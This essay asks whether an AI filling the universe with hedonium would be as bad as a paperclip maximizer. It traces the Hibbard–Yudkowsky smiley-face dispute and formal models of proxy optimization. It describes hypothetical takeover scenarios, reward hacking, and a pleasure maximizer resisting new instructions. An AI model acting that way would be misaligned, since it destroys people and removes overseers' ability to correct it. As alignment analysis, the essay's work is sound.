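# Hedonium and the paperclip maximizer: would a universe of uniform bliss be worth anything?

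## What are hedonium and the paperclip maximizer, and what does comparing them claim?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. Both belong to thought experiments about a machine powerful enough to remake the world around a single aim. AI alignment is the field concerned with giving AI systems the goals people would want them to have. Some writers in this field argue that an AI that filled the universe with hedonium would, by most human values, do about as badly as one that filled it with paperclips. This claim seems strange at first, because the hedonium universe would contain roughly as much happiness as physics allows and the paperclip universe would contain none.

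### Pleasure and its rivals

Hedonium matters to moral philosophy because of classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. "Pleasure" here covers every experience that feels good, from a hot bath to the satisfaction of finishing a proof, and "pain" covers everything unpleasant. Classical utilitarianism combines hedonism, the view that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels to the one living it, with the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. If ten people each have a balance of 8 units of pleasure, the total is 80. A hundred people with a balance of 1 each have a total of 100, so a classical utilitarian ranks the hundred higher. It doesn't matter whose pleasure it is, or whether the total rises because existing beings become happier or because new happy beings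 come into existence.

Pluralism about value is the view that several things, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, are good for their own sake. Two women might be equally happy in their marriages, though one is loved by her husband and the other has been deceived by hers for thirty years without finding out. If their experiences match, a hedonist has to count the two lives as equally good for the women living them, but a pluralist can hold that the deceived woman missed something. The philosopher Theron Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists accept that pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it, but think other things are too.

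A terminal value is something valued for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of this debate, illustrates this in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a brother whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants her to live, and English uses the word "want" for both. But if he came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her and would still want her to live just as much. He values the penicillin only instrumentally, as a means of keeping her alive.

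Yudkowsky also puts the example into numbers. A utility function assigns 1 to the outcome where the sister lives and 0 to the one where she dies. Beliefs supply the probabilities, for example a 0.9 chance that she lives with penicillin and 0.3 without. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, here 0.9 and 0.3, and an ideal decision-maker takes the action with the higher total. Terminal values are part of the utility function, while instrumental values come from beliefs about what leads to what and change when those beliefs change. Below, a "maximizer" is an agent that chooses in this way, and its utility function can contain anything.

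### Why paperclips?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a paperclip maximizer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not share human motives. Its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. If its programmers mistakenly gave it that goal, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

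The *Paperclip maximizer* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, gives a more exact definition. The AI's utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, and everything it does is a means to increasing that total. It would gather matter and energy, do whatever science helped it spread through the galaxies, and keep its goal unchanged, because an AI that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them. It would be indifferent to people, but it could use the atoms they are made of.

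Paperclips were chosen deliberately because they carry little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike winning wars or curing cancer, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place. An AI that maximized suffering would instead have illustrated the danger of cruel machines, and the universe it made would be worse than an empty one. A universe of paperclips is about as good as an empty one, which is hardly good at all. According to Arbital, a paperclip should strike us as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning even to someone ready to find value in very alien things. Other pointless goals would work as well. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses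 digits of pi and artificial diamonds.

So people who compare hedonium to paperclips are criticizing it as empty, not cruel. When they call the two futures "equally bad", they mean that both would be far less valuable than the future could have been.

Alignment writers also use "paperclip maximizer" loosely, for any AI whose goal differs from human preferences enough to leave a world that people would find worthless. In that sense, a pleasure maximizer might be a paperclip maximizer by definition, so the comparison is only worth arguing about if the term refers to an AI that literally makes paperclips.

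### What hedonium would be

Until now, the only way to increase pleasure in the world has been through people and other animals, so more pleasure has roughly meant more happy lives. Technology could change this. Once it is possible to build beings very unlike us that can feel pleasure, the way to get the most pleasure may look nothing like the way to get the most happy lives. The argument in *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, depends on this point.

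Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might proceed. It would first make "computronium", matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible, and run digital minds on it in states of euphoria. Memory, sensory perception, language and planning all use computation, so the AI would leave them out if pleasure doesn't require them, perhaps keeping only the circuitry of reward. It might simulate even that circuitry coarsely, skipping the lower-level workings of neurons. It might also store the results of frequently repeated computations in a table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. It would use the computation it saved to produce more pleasure, but would avoid shortcuts that spoiled the pleasure by its own definition. The charge concerns the value of hedonium, not whether it would be conscious, so the bliss is assumed to be really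 felt.

Descriptions of hedonium tend to make it ecstatic. LessWrong's short entry describes it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. But its pleasure may be less intense than that. Simon Knutsson (2017), commenting on a blog post by Carl Shulman, points out that a utilitarian designer would aim for the largest sum of pleasure, not the strongest pleasure. Suppose one design yields 100 units of pleasure for 50 joules of energy, or 2 units per joule, and another yields 3 units for 1 joule. The second is hedonium because it yields more pleasure per joule, even if each of its minds feels only mild pleasure. Knutsson also doubts that pleasure comes in units that can be added up, and without such units "as much pleasure as possible" has no clear meaning. The charge assumes that such units exist, as classical utilitarianism does.

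The word "hedonium" dates from Shulman's 2012 post, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*. Older texts say "orgasmium". A broader term is "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much as possible of whatever a utilitarian theory counts as good. This is the same as hedonium only if that good is pleasure rather than, say, the satisfaction of preferences. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* extends the term to whatever a given agent's utility function ranks highest, so by that definition a paperclip maximizer's utilitronium is paperclips. The same entry says that no uniform arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values, which is most of the point of comparing hedonium to paperclips. Writers on the subject use "tiling" to mean filling all available space and matter with copies of one pattern, whether hedonium or paperclips.

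### The charge, premise by premise

Writers have put the charge in different ways since it first appeared in discussions of AI in the early 2000s. The argument is as follows.

1. An AI that maximized total pleasure would turn the matter it could reach into hedonium.
2. Hedonium lacks most of what humans value.
3. A future that lacks those things has almost no value by human lights, however much pleasure it holds.
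4. A future of paperclips has almost no value by human lights either.
5. So, by human lights, the two futures are about equally bad.

Premise 1 is a prediction about what a certain kind of machine would do. "The matter it could reach" is less than the whole universe, because space is expanding and nothing travels faster than light. *Losing the Future*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the limit at a few billion galaxies.

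Premise 2 concerns terminal values. If people wanted friendship only for the pleasure it brings, a universe of hedonium would lack nothing they valued in friendship. The premise therefore depends on what alignment writers call the complexity of value, the thesis that what humans care about does not reduce to one or a few simple rules. According to LessWrong's entry, people who find hedonium undesirable argue in the opposite direction, using this as evidence that terminal values do not all reduce to happiness. Someone with independent grounds for either claim can infer the other, but using each to support the other would be circular.

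The words "however much pleasure it holds" in premise 3 rule out a position open to pluralists, that an astronomical quantity of bliss makes up for hedonium's lack of friendship and knowledge. The premise applies what Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value.

"By human lights" is also ambiguous. It could refer to what people say when someone describes hedonium to them, or to what they would value with full information and after careful thought. Bostrom had something like the second meaning in mind when he suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had deliberated about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Defenders of the charge generally need the second meaning, since first reactions to strange scenarios are a poor guide to what anyone values. On either meaning, a classical utilitarian could accept the whole argument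 and reply that human values are mistaken. Concluding that nobody should build a pleasure maximizer requires the further premise that human values are the right standard, which usually goes unstated.

Premise 4 is there for comparison. It says "almost" because people do have some small use for paperclips.

### Three claims under the same words

People who call hedonium "no better than paperclips" can mean quite different things by it.

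People who compare the two sometimes mean that hedonium is worth nothing. Yudkowsky comes close to this in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition. It spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. He writes that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss on its own means that "the Future becomes null", though he adds that this isn't true of every dimension. The same essay opens with a weaker claim, that a future cut off from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth".

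These claims are different, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares make the second one in their 2025 supplement. They imagine galaxies tiled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever, and they call this a tragedy "relative to" the richer and more varied future that could have existed. On this view, hedonium may be worth something, but only a tiny fraction of what the best future would be worth. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines a "near-best" future as one that achieves at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future as one that achieves at least 50 percent. The tiny-fraction claim would put hedonium far below both thresholds.

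Suppose the best future is worth 1, paperclips 0, and hedonium 0.001. Hedonium then loses 99.9 percent of the possible value and paperclips lose 100 percent, so it is fair to call them about equally bad compared with the best future. But if those two were the only options, anyone who accepted the figures should choose hedonium without hesitation. If value grows in proportion to the space a civilization fills, hedonium filling a few billion galaxies would be worth as much as the best possible life filling a few million, which is vastly more than human history has contained. Someone who thinks hedonium is worth nothing has no reason to prefer it to paperclips.

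The two claims also imply different choices under uncertainty. Suppose the choice is between hedonium for certain and a gamble that yields the best future with some probability and paperclips otherwise. If hedonium is worth nothing, the gamble is better however small the chance of the best future. If hedonium is worth 0.001, the gamble has the higher expected value only when that chance is above one in a thousand.

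The remaining claim is that a utilitarian maximizer would treat whoever was in its way just as a paperclip maximizer would. Joe Carlsmith makes this claim in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a utilitarian agent with enough power would, at least in theory, have reason to take them apart and make hedonium from the atoms. Carlsmith notes that an agent that cared only about filling space with its favourite pattern would have the same reason whatever the pattern was, because people as they are now are unlikely to fit it.

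Carlsmith then separates two fears that talk of AIs with "the wrong values" lumps together: that the AIs will kill everyone and take what belongs to others, and that they will steer the future according to their values and leave it nearly worthless. He imagines a community of people who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their own garages and warehouses with paperclips. Their hobby may be pointless, but they threaten nobody, and by ordinary liberal standards what they do with their own property is their own business.

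Likewise, a law-abiding community that made hedonium only from matter it owned would harm no one, but whether the hedonium was worth anything would remain an open question. Even if hedonium were the most valuable stuff possible, that would not change the fact that a machine had killed everyone to make it. The numbered argument concerns only the value of the resulting futures, not the conduct that brings them about. Its conclusion is compatible both with the view that hedonium is worth nothing and with the view that it is worth a tiny fraction of the best future.

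## Where did the comparison come from?

The objection to hedonium grew out of a narrower dispute about how to build a safe machine. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should value human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill space with objects that merely resembled happy people. Neither man was discussing utilitarianism, and the universe Yudkowsky described would have had no pleasure in it. Over the next decade, the objection came to apply to a machine that knew exactly what pleasure was and produced as much of it as possible.

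### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) wanted something better than Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids Asimov's fictional robots to injure a human being. Hibbard thought rules were too ambiguous to constrain a machine cleverer than its makers, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to shape the machine's motives instead, through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat rewarded behaviour and avoid penalised behaviour.

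Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the source of reward and penalty. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions would count as rewards too, producing a motive that Hibbard called love.

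The column summarized a draft of a book that came out in 2002. In the column, Hibbard warned against a crude version of maximizing happiness, though people who retell the dispute tend to remember him as the man who wanted to maximize it. A machine that valued only average human happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. Three people with happiness of 9, 9 and 3 have an average of 7, and if the third dies, the average rises to 9. Hibbard's model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed, but he didn't explain how to turn that into a reward signal.

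Yudkowsky published his own, much longer plan, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in the same year (2001). In it he mentioned a story that a sceptic might tell, about an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone in the process. The story is essentially the paperclip maximizer with a different goal, two years before Bostrom's paper. But Yudkowsky brought it up to argue against it. He wrote that the story has emotional force because everyone who hears it knows that the behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI could be built that fully understood the complex judgement behind that reaction, its designers might not have to make compromises. Hibbard later defended something close to this position against him.

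### Mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued on SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing power must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed that the threshold might be 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognized happiness.

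Yudkowsky answered that "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the rule would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

These failures differ. People on euphoride would really feel good, so anyone who objects to that future is objecting to that kind of happiness as a goal. The mannequins would feel nothing, because the detector is at fault. Hibbard gave the same answer to both. He wrote that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that connected human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values much more about her. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice,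 but this had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example changed from mannequins to smiley faces in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter called *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a machine built that way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If so, would the galaxy "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces"? In the version published in 2008, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, he answers that it might. The AI would appear to work during development and fail catastrophically once it was smarter than its programmers.

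Hibbard felt misrepresented. He wrote in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. On a later web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a person.

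In his first reply, under the same subject line, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or by email, and the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. He also thought the mistake was a general one. He illustrated this with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but which learned to detect cloudy days instead. That looks foolish only to someone who knows that the programmers wanted it to detect tanks, and a network the size of a galaxy, given the same pictures, could have learned the same thing.

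Yudkowsky made the point more exactly on 12 June. A superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, he wrote, but that doesn't mean it would classify them as its designers would wish. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked "minus". The rules "human smiles are good" and "smile-shaped things are good" both fit all fifteen. They give different answers only when the machine meets its first smiley, and by then it may be powerful enough to make so many smileys that its designers' disapproval carries little weight. More intelligence doesn't help, because the smiley isn't labelled with the class the designers wanted it in.

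By this time Hibbard had given up the hard-wired detector. His 2004 design had two learning processes, one that kept learning from people what counts as human and as happy, and one that learned how to make people happy by that standard. Yudkowsky saw no real difference between this design and the earlier one. If the first process is rewarded when people agree with it, he argued, the machine could fill space with tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" In his last message, Hibbard replied that people agree on classifications well enough to understand one another, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn the consensus, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not human.

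Yudkowsky was right on the main point. A machine can know that its designers didn't mean smileys and still go on making them, if its reward system scores smileys highly. Under Hibbard's 2001 plan, a machine that never confused smiles with happiness would serve people worse, because it would still pursue the smiles. Yudkowsky showed that intelligence alone doesn't prevent this failure, but he did not show that every system trained by reinforcement must fail this way, which is what Hibbard kept asking him to show. He returned to the dispute in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*.

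Hibbard conceded a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). By then his goal for the machine was people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he recognized that the machine could earn more reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He wrote that this made the argument about smiley faces "moot". This failure also differs from the smiley-face one because the modified people might be truly satisfied.

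### When the machine gets happiness right

Midway through the 2006 exchange, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to test his view against a stronger design. The machine would recognize people's emotions as accurately as any human. It would gain nothing by killing unhappy people or multiplying the population. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness and model what makes each person happy in the long run. Another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, replied that such a machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on.

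Hibbard's answer to Powell drew on a distinction in psychology between hedonic well-being, or pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, or living fully and realizing one's potential. He wanted the machine to value the second. Powell said that leaving the pleasure centres on was long-term life satisfaction, and that if it wasn't, the machine could find the "satisfaction centers" and leave those on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize someone in that state as having long-term life satisfaction. We use the phrase for people who are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation.

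Powell then shifted his objection from what the machine would detect to what it cared about. He wrote that he cared about what people say they want and had "a complex, rich moral system", whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about making people happy, which was "not enough" however Hibbard patched it. This objection would hold even if the machine correctly identified happiness and gave it to everyone.

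Powell and Hibbard disagreed about what the machine would do, but they agreed that a world of people with their pleasure centres switched on would be bad. Hibbard defended his proposal by saying he had never meant pleasure. A convinced hedonist would have asked them both why that world would be bad, but no hedonist took part.

Bostrom had put the two kinds of failure next to each other in 2003, in the paper that introduced the paperclip maximizer. Just after the paperclip example, he described a subtler mistake. A superintelligence might bring about a future that people would now judge desirable but that turned out to be a false utopia, without things essential to human flourishing. He didn't say that such a future would consist of pleasure or that it would be as bad as paperclips.

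Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 to 2009 gave a general theory of why hedonium might be nearly as bad as paperclips, based on the complexity and fragility of value. The title of his 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, summarizes that theory. In a shortened version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he wrote that people often respond to the problem of building a safe superintelligence by proposing a simple design that is supposed to be enough. He recommended instead that the machine learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection. He still cited Hibbard's 2001 column, but as one example of a mistake that any short description of a good future would repeat.

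### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, apply this to moral theories. They ask the reader to imagine an all-powerful genie who will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what its master tells it. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it will use all available resources to fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

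This is hedonium, though the passage doesn't use the word. Muehlhauser and Helm are more careful about an actual machine than about the genie. They say the machine "might, for example," do the same, but that nobody can predict its behaviour exactly, because everything would depend on how the programmers specified pleasure.

They consider two definitions of pleasure. In one account from neuroscience, pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations that aren't pleasant in themselves. A machine told to maximize human pleasure in this sense could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that one easily produced experience, such as lying still on the ground, received all of it. If the programmers instead defined pleasure as any signal that functions as a reward, the machine could make trillions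 of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to as high a number as it could.

Muehlhauser and Helm infer from these cases that pleasure is not the only thing we value, since we react badly to worlds in which it is more or less maximized. The cases don't all support that equally well. A hedonist could say of the last one that a high number in a register isn't pleasure, so the programmers got the definition wrong, the same kind of error as in Hibbard's detector. The case of the people lying on the ground is harder to dismiss, because they really are in bliss. The genie's universe is the hardest to dismiss, because the genie has made no mistake about pleasure.

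Muehlhauser and Helm say the genie is dangerous because it is enormously powerful and because it is literal, following precise rules and ignoring the common sense people take for granted. Literalness is a defect if you ask for something you didn't quite mean. But a classical utilitarian who asked for the greatest total pleasure would get what they meant, so anyone who still finds the result terrible has to object to classical utilitarianism.

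Even so, the chapter finds problems with other goals besides hedonism. Muehlhauser and Helm say that a machine built to minimize human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. A machine built to satisfy people's desires might rewire them to desire nothing except lying on the ground, because that is easier than giving everyone what they want now. This is the error Hibbard admitted in the same year. The chapter also mentions paperclips, but to make the separate point that a machine very good at achieving its goals needn't be honest, modest or open to moral argument. Muehlhauser and Helm never say that the hedonist universe and the paperclip universe would be equally worthless. Their conclusion is about what people value, and they don't address whether people are right to value it.

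### The words

The vocabulary developed in forums and blogs, which makes it hard to date. LessWrong's wiki had an entry titled "Orgasmium", which its editors later renamed "Hedonium". "Utilitronium" got its own entry on 7 June 2010. The person who created that entry noted that the word was missing from Wikipedia and hard to find with a search engine, but that the concept came up in some LessWrong comments, so the concept is older than the entry. A related phrase, "utilitronium shockwave", describes the conversion of all matter in the universe into utilitronium, in a wave that spreads at nearly the speed of light.

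Some readers wanted to treat orgasmium and utilitronium as the same thing. A contributor to LessWrong's old discussion page objected that utilitronium need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium itself experiences bliss. For example, the paperclip maximizer's utilitronium feels nothing.

The EA Forum's entry traces "hedonium" to Carl Shulman's March 2012 post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* It also credits him with defining "dolorium", the arrangement of resources that produces as much pain as possible. The entry cites only the post itself as evidence, so somebody may have used "hedonium" earlier in a comment or an email. The new word probably helped the discussion, because "orgasmium" sounds like a joke about pleasure and people who want the substance made can say "hedonium" without embarrassment.

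The comparison has no known inventor. Bostrom contributed the paperclip example, and the idea of a universe tiled with tiny blissful minds developed over several years of argument among a number of people. "Utilitarian paperclip" never became a standard name for it.

### Later versions

Critics have since applied the comparison to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of using money and careers that do the most good. Some of its members are utilitarians. An entrant in a contest for criticisms of the movement argued that it had in practice equated the good with total happiness, and was therefore a happiness maximizer, like the dangerous AI. According to this argument, the particular goal hardly matters, because a world built to one person's idea of the good would look like a dystopia to everyone whose idea was even slightly different, just as a world full of binder clips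 would horrify a paperclip maximizer.

That complaint is very different from Powell's. It would apply equally to a movement that maximized knowledge or friendship, and it has no bearing on whether a universe of bliss would be worth having. The analogy with a machine is also weak, because a maximizer has a single utility function, while the critic's own essay describes a movement whose members disagree about whether to put malaria, animals or future generations first. The critic ends by recommending that effective altruists govern a diverse set of people pursuing different goods, which is a proposal about who should have power.

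The older version of the objection still appears in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), where Francis Heylighen, a complex systems theorist in Brussels, retells the dispute after the legend of King Midas and Bostrom's paperclips. He presents the smiley faces as Yudkowsky's "slightly more realistic version" of the paperclip fable and cites the 2011 paper, though Yudkowsky had already thought of the mannequins in May 2003. In Heylighen's account, the AI learns for itself that happy people tend to smile and starts counting smiling faces, whereas in Hibbard's plan the designers chose facial expressions, voices and body language and would have wired them in.

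Heylighen reports Hibbard's objection that a machine which reduced happiness to smileys would hardly be intelligent. Heylighen still thinks the problem is real, and he connects it with reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a loophole that earns its reward without doing the intended task, much as schools do when they teach to the test. But he also argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, pick up human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. This resembles Hibbard's claim that a machine could learn the human consensus. If Heylighen is right, the smiley-face story is much less convincing, at least for systems that act on what they have learned. His argument doesn't help someone defending hedonium, though, because the Golem Genie already fully understands what pleasure is.

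## Would a pleasure maximizer leave room for anything else?

Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that their Golem Genie puts all available resources into pleasure. The argument for expecting a real machine to do the same is that hedonium would produce more pleasure from the same energy. Suppose a village of a hundred people runs on 10,000 watts, roughly what a hundred human bodies burn, and the villagers together feel 500 units of pleasure a second. If the best hedonium yields 3 units per joule, the same power would produce 30,000 units a second. The AI counts the village's friendships and songs only through those 500 units, so it would increase its total by taking the village apart and using the power for hedonium.

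The gain needn't be large, either. If the villagers somehow felt 29,000 units a second, the AI would still convert them, because it plans for billions of years and the extra 1,000 units a second would eventually make up for the energy spent on the work. Someone who valued friendship as well as pleasure would stop when a little more pleasure was no longer worth another lost friendship. The AI never reaches that point because it gives friendship a weight of zero.

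Under a pleasure maximizer, other things would survive only if they used no resources or helped to produce pleasure. Almost everything uses some, since even a thought takes energy. But the AI would keep its power stations, probes and the machinery it plans with, so a hedonium universe would not be strictly uniform. It would also keep friendship if minds with friends turned out to yield the most pleasure per joule.

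### A model with three values left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts this argument into mathematical form. It describes the world by a list of numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. Raising any attribute increases the person's utility but also uses more of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose goal, the "proxy", counts some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot keeps raising the proxy score until no possible state scores higher, or forever if there is no highest score.

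Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair.

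The same equations can describe an AI that counts only pleasure and omits friendship, knowledge and freedom. Each of these three can fall as low as zero, and the AI reduces them evenly to make room for more pleasure.

| Pleasure | Friendship, knowledge and freedom (each) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If friendship were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources for slightly more pleasure. The new state would be possible and score higher by the robot's measure, so the robot would not have settled yet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad.

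Their main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will drive the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever method the robot uses. The proof starts with the state that contains the most pleasure of all the possible states the person would accept. If friendship can still fall from its level in that state, the robot can trade some of it for more pleasure than any acceptable state contains.

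This guarantee holds exactly when the set of possible states that reach any given level of utility is "compact", which loosely means that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns are enough for this, together with some technical conditions, if the utility gained by putting slightly more resources into an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. But suppose someone values pleasure and friendship one for one, and both take the same resources to produce. A robot could then trade friendship for pleasure without end and never make that person worse off. A pluralist who thinks that enough bliss makes up for everything else has values more like these, so using the theorem against them would assume that they are wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classical utilitarian, because they care only about pleasure and a proxy for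 pleasure omits nothing they value.

The requirement of a low floor also fits a website better than it fits hedonium. A community's well-being can fall far below zero, into harassment and hatred, whereas friendship in a hedonium universe only falls to zero, since nobody there is lonely. In the table, this leaves half the value of the best possible state, which would just qualify as "mostly-great" by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition. Even with a hundred attributes instead of four, the best state would be worth 100 and the all-pleasure state 10. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a maximizer can drive everything except pleasure to zero and still leave a future worth far more than paperclips. For that future to have almost no value, people's values would have to combine in a way that penalizes missing attributes more than addition does.

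Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be avoided. If the robot has to leave the omitted attributes as they are, any increase in the proxy is a real gain. The person can also keep changing the proxy to count whatever currently adds the most utility for the resources it takes. In the table's top row that is pleasure, which adds nearly three times as much as the others. An AI told to increase pleasure would therefore do good at first, provided it didn't waste resources. When pleasure reached 5, someone would have to give it new instructions. A pleasure maximizer would have a reason to prevent this, because the new instructions would mean less pleasure.

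### Where pleasure stops being a good guide

While pleasure rises from 2 to 5, an observer who saw only the total couldn't tell this AI from one that shared all four values. Alignment writers call what happens next extremal Goodhart. Two measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge at the extremes, so a machine that maximizes one eventually reaches a point where that measure no longer tracks the other. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

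*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2018), starts with grip strength. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but in the data he shows, the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. He finds the same pattern in research on happiness. Scandinavian countries score highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives. Yet everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from easy cases like these, which don't settle which component the word refers to. Yudkowsky's fifteen pictures have the same defect when used as training examples.

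Alexander thinks people learn morality this way too. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But he writes that, at the extremes, utilitarianism implies that we should "tile the universe with rats on heroin", and the other views have equally strange implications.

But grip strength is a poor model, as Alexander notices. If the correlation between arm and grip strength were 0.8, someone five standard deviations above average in arm strength would on average be about four above in grip, which is still extraordinary. By analogy, the most pleasant possible universe would probably be very good in other respects, but not the best. Alexander instead uses a map of the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. After that, the Red Line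 goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. He thinks his moral sense amounts to following both lines at once, so either destination appals him.

The map illustrates a total divergence without explaining it. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* offers an explanation for pleasure, which is that technology could separate it from the happy lives that have been its only source. That would cause a far greater divergence than an imperfect correlation would, but knowing where the lines go doesn't settle which destination is right. Alexander says this is a difficulty for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of morality. Someone who believes that moral facts hold independently of that conception could discover that Richmond was the right destination.

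### What the paperclip picture takes for granted

So far the AI has been a perfect maximizer. Carlsmith lists several easily overlooked assumptions in the image of a paperclip maximizer. Its values are linear in resources, so the billionth galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. It cares equally about all times, however distant. It has only one basic value, and it makes the same structure again and again, which makes the whole picture seem boring.

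Most of this picture follows from the definition of classical utilitarianism, so an AI that truly maximized total pleasure would fit it better than most AIs anyone is likely to build.

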